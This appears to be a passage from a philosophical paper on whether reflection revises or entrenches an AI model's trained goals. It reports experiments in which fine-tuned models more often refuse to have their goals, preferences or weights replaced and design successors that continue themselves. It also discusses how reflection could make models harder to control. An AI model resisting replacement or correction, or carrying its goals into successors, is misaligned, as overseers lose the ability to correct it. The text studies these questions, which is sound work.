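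None of these experiments adequately tests the prediction that reflection revises trained goals, because in each of them a model thought about a case rather than examining one of its own values. A better experiment could start from Betley's method. Researchers would train one model to take pointless risks and another to be honest, and measure both dispositions in many different choices. They would then have each model examine its disposition at length, while a control group reasoned for as long about something else, and measure the choices again, both in the same conversation and in a new one. The results would favour revision if the first model gave up its taste for risk and the second kept its honesty, and entrenchment if both models found reasons for whatever they had been trained to do.

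### Why a rejected goal returns in the next conversation

The new conversation matters because a language model's weights stay fixed while people use it. The model produces each piece of its answer from the conversation so far, including any reasoning it has just written, so a conclusion it reaches can affect the rest of that conversation. The next conversation starts from the same weights, without the text of the last one.

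Suppose a language model tutors pupils, and training has given it a preference for long sessions. On Monday it reasons that extra minutes don't help the pupil, so it ends the session after twenty. On Tuesday it meets a different pupil without Monday's reasoning in its context, and its preference for long sessions is as strong as before. It may reason the same way again, since whatever led it to that conclusion is also in its weights. But if it does so in only 30 sessions out of 100, it will keep the other 70 pupils too long, however good the argument is.

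A person who gives up an end usually remembers doing so, and the memory helps her when the old motive comes back. Some AI systems instead save notes that the model can read in later conversations. If the tutor wrote down that long sessions don't help, it would find the note on Tuesday. But the note would be just one more text to consider, and the tutor might still act on its trained preference.

Zhang and colleagues compared how far prompts, reasoning and further training could shift each of ten values in two small models, and identified the least intensive method that was enough. A prompt was enough in 13 of the 20 cases, and reasoning in 2 more. Four needed further training, and they thought the last would need changes to the original training. A note to oneself is a kind of prompt, so we might expect it to work for many values and fail for the most deeply rooted ones.

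The other way to make a conclusion last is to train the model on it. Developers could add the tutor's reasoning about minutes to its training data, in which case they would decide whether its reflection has any lasting effect. They could also design a system that adjusts its own weights as it works, which researchers call online learning. That system would make lasting changes to itself, possibly before anyone had checked whether its conclusions were sound.

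### Models that identify with their goals

There is some evidence that a model's statements about itself can alter its choices if it is trained on them. In *The Role of Self-Concept in Language Models*, Hao and Ho (2026) fine-tuned five open models on short dialogues that answered questions about what "I" refers to. They trained a separate version for each of five answers, including the model's weights, the process now running, its goal and its preferences. They trained each version on 1,200 dialogues, none of which expressed a wish, an intention or a value judgement.

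Hao and Ho then described a maintainer who proposes a permanent change that will not affect the model's performance, and asked the model whether it approved. Versions that identified with their preferences refused to have them replaced 24 percentage points more often than the original models did. Those that identified with their goal refused to have it replaced 8 points more often, and those that identified with their weights refused to have them deleted 45 points more often. In 14 of 20 comparisons, the versions were more willing than the original models to give up things they did not identify with, so they had not become more protective in general.

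The models that identified with their goal were also willing to be shut down if the goal survived. They agreed 95 per cent of the time to a proposal to end the current system and hand its work to an identical one, compared with 47 per cent for the original models. Hao and Ho also report that when these models had control over a successor, they tended to build it as a continuation of themselves. A goal could therefore outlast the model that had it, whether or not any model had examined it.

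These results favour entrenchment and resemble Korsgaard's idea that people get their reasons from descriptions under which they value themselves. Hao and Ho cite her among the philosophers whose accounts of identity informed their design. But the text they used for goals is closer to Frankfurt's view. They told the model that it did not matter what its objective was or how it came to have it, because "whatever it is, it is what you are."

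The models did not reach by reflection the view that replacing their goal would produce a different individual. The definitions behind the dialogues stated it. A model that has learned this, and has read a great deal of human writing about survival, could easily go on to refuse the replacement. The choices were also hypothetical, and nobody offered the models an argument that their goals were bad. Still, the experiment suggests that whether a reflective system gives up a goal may depend partly on whether its developers taught it to identify itself with that goal.

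### Reflection on one's own goals

Ward thinks that a system must be capable of self-reflection to count as a person. He connects this ability with Frankfurt's second-order volitions, because a person who can ask whether she wants to be moved by her present desires can try to change them. In 2025 he found no work that investigated whether AI systems can reflect in the way Frankfurt's theory requires. It was unclear to him what such reflection would mean for an AI system, or whether we could plausibly describe any existing system as doing it.

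Ward asks what mechanism would let a system reflect and change its goals. Reasoning within a conversation might be enough, or the system might need some form of online learning. On Watson's account, Monday's reasoning would be enough for the tutor's goal to lose its standing, but it would not change what the tutor does with Tuesday's pupil. Ward also asks when in training such abilities develop, which researchers cannot learn by testing only finished models.

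He notes that the usual picture of a rational agent, which maximises a fixed measure of value, does not allow for this kind of reflection. He thinks a system that could evaluate its values might be substantially harder to align and control. It could ask how it came to have its goals and whether it endorses them, and it might have a particular reason not to endorse them if people had controlled it too coercively.

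In January 2026, Anthropic published a constitution for Claude, which it uses in training. Anthropic hopes that Claude will endorse the document's values after careful reflection. It invites Claude to question them and says it wants to know if Claude comes to disagree. It also acknowledges that training on the document shapes Claude's endorsement, so it does not treat that endorsement as strong evidence that the document is right.

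Anthropic does not leave all of Claude's values open to revision in this way. The constitution lists a few things that Claude must never do, such as helping to make weapons that could kill very large numbers of people, and Anthropic wants Claude to keep to these limits even when an argument against them seems strong. It also wants Claude to give very high priority to not undermining human oversight of AI, and it does not want this priority to depend on Claude's reasoning from its other values. The main reason is that training is still imperfect, so Claude might have mistaken values without knowing it.

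If training works as Anthropic intends, these commitments will survive reflection whatever it concludes, so the constitution entrenches them by design. The other values are open to revision only in a limited sense, because Anthropic asks Claude to report disagreements but decides itself whether to change the document or the training. A statement of endorsement in one conversation would not show that Claude endorses any of these values on reflection, because a model can learn to make such statements from the document itself.
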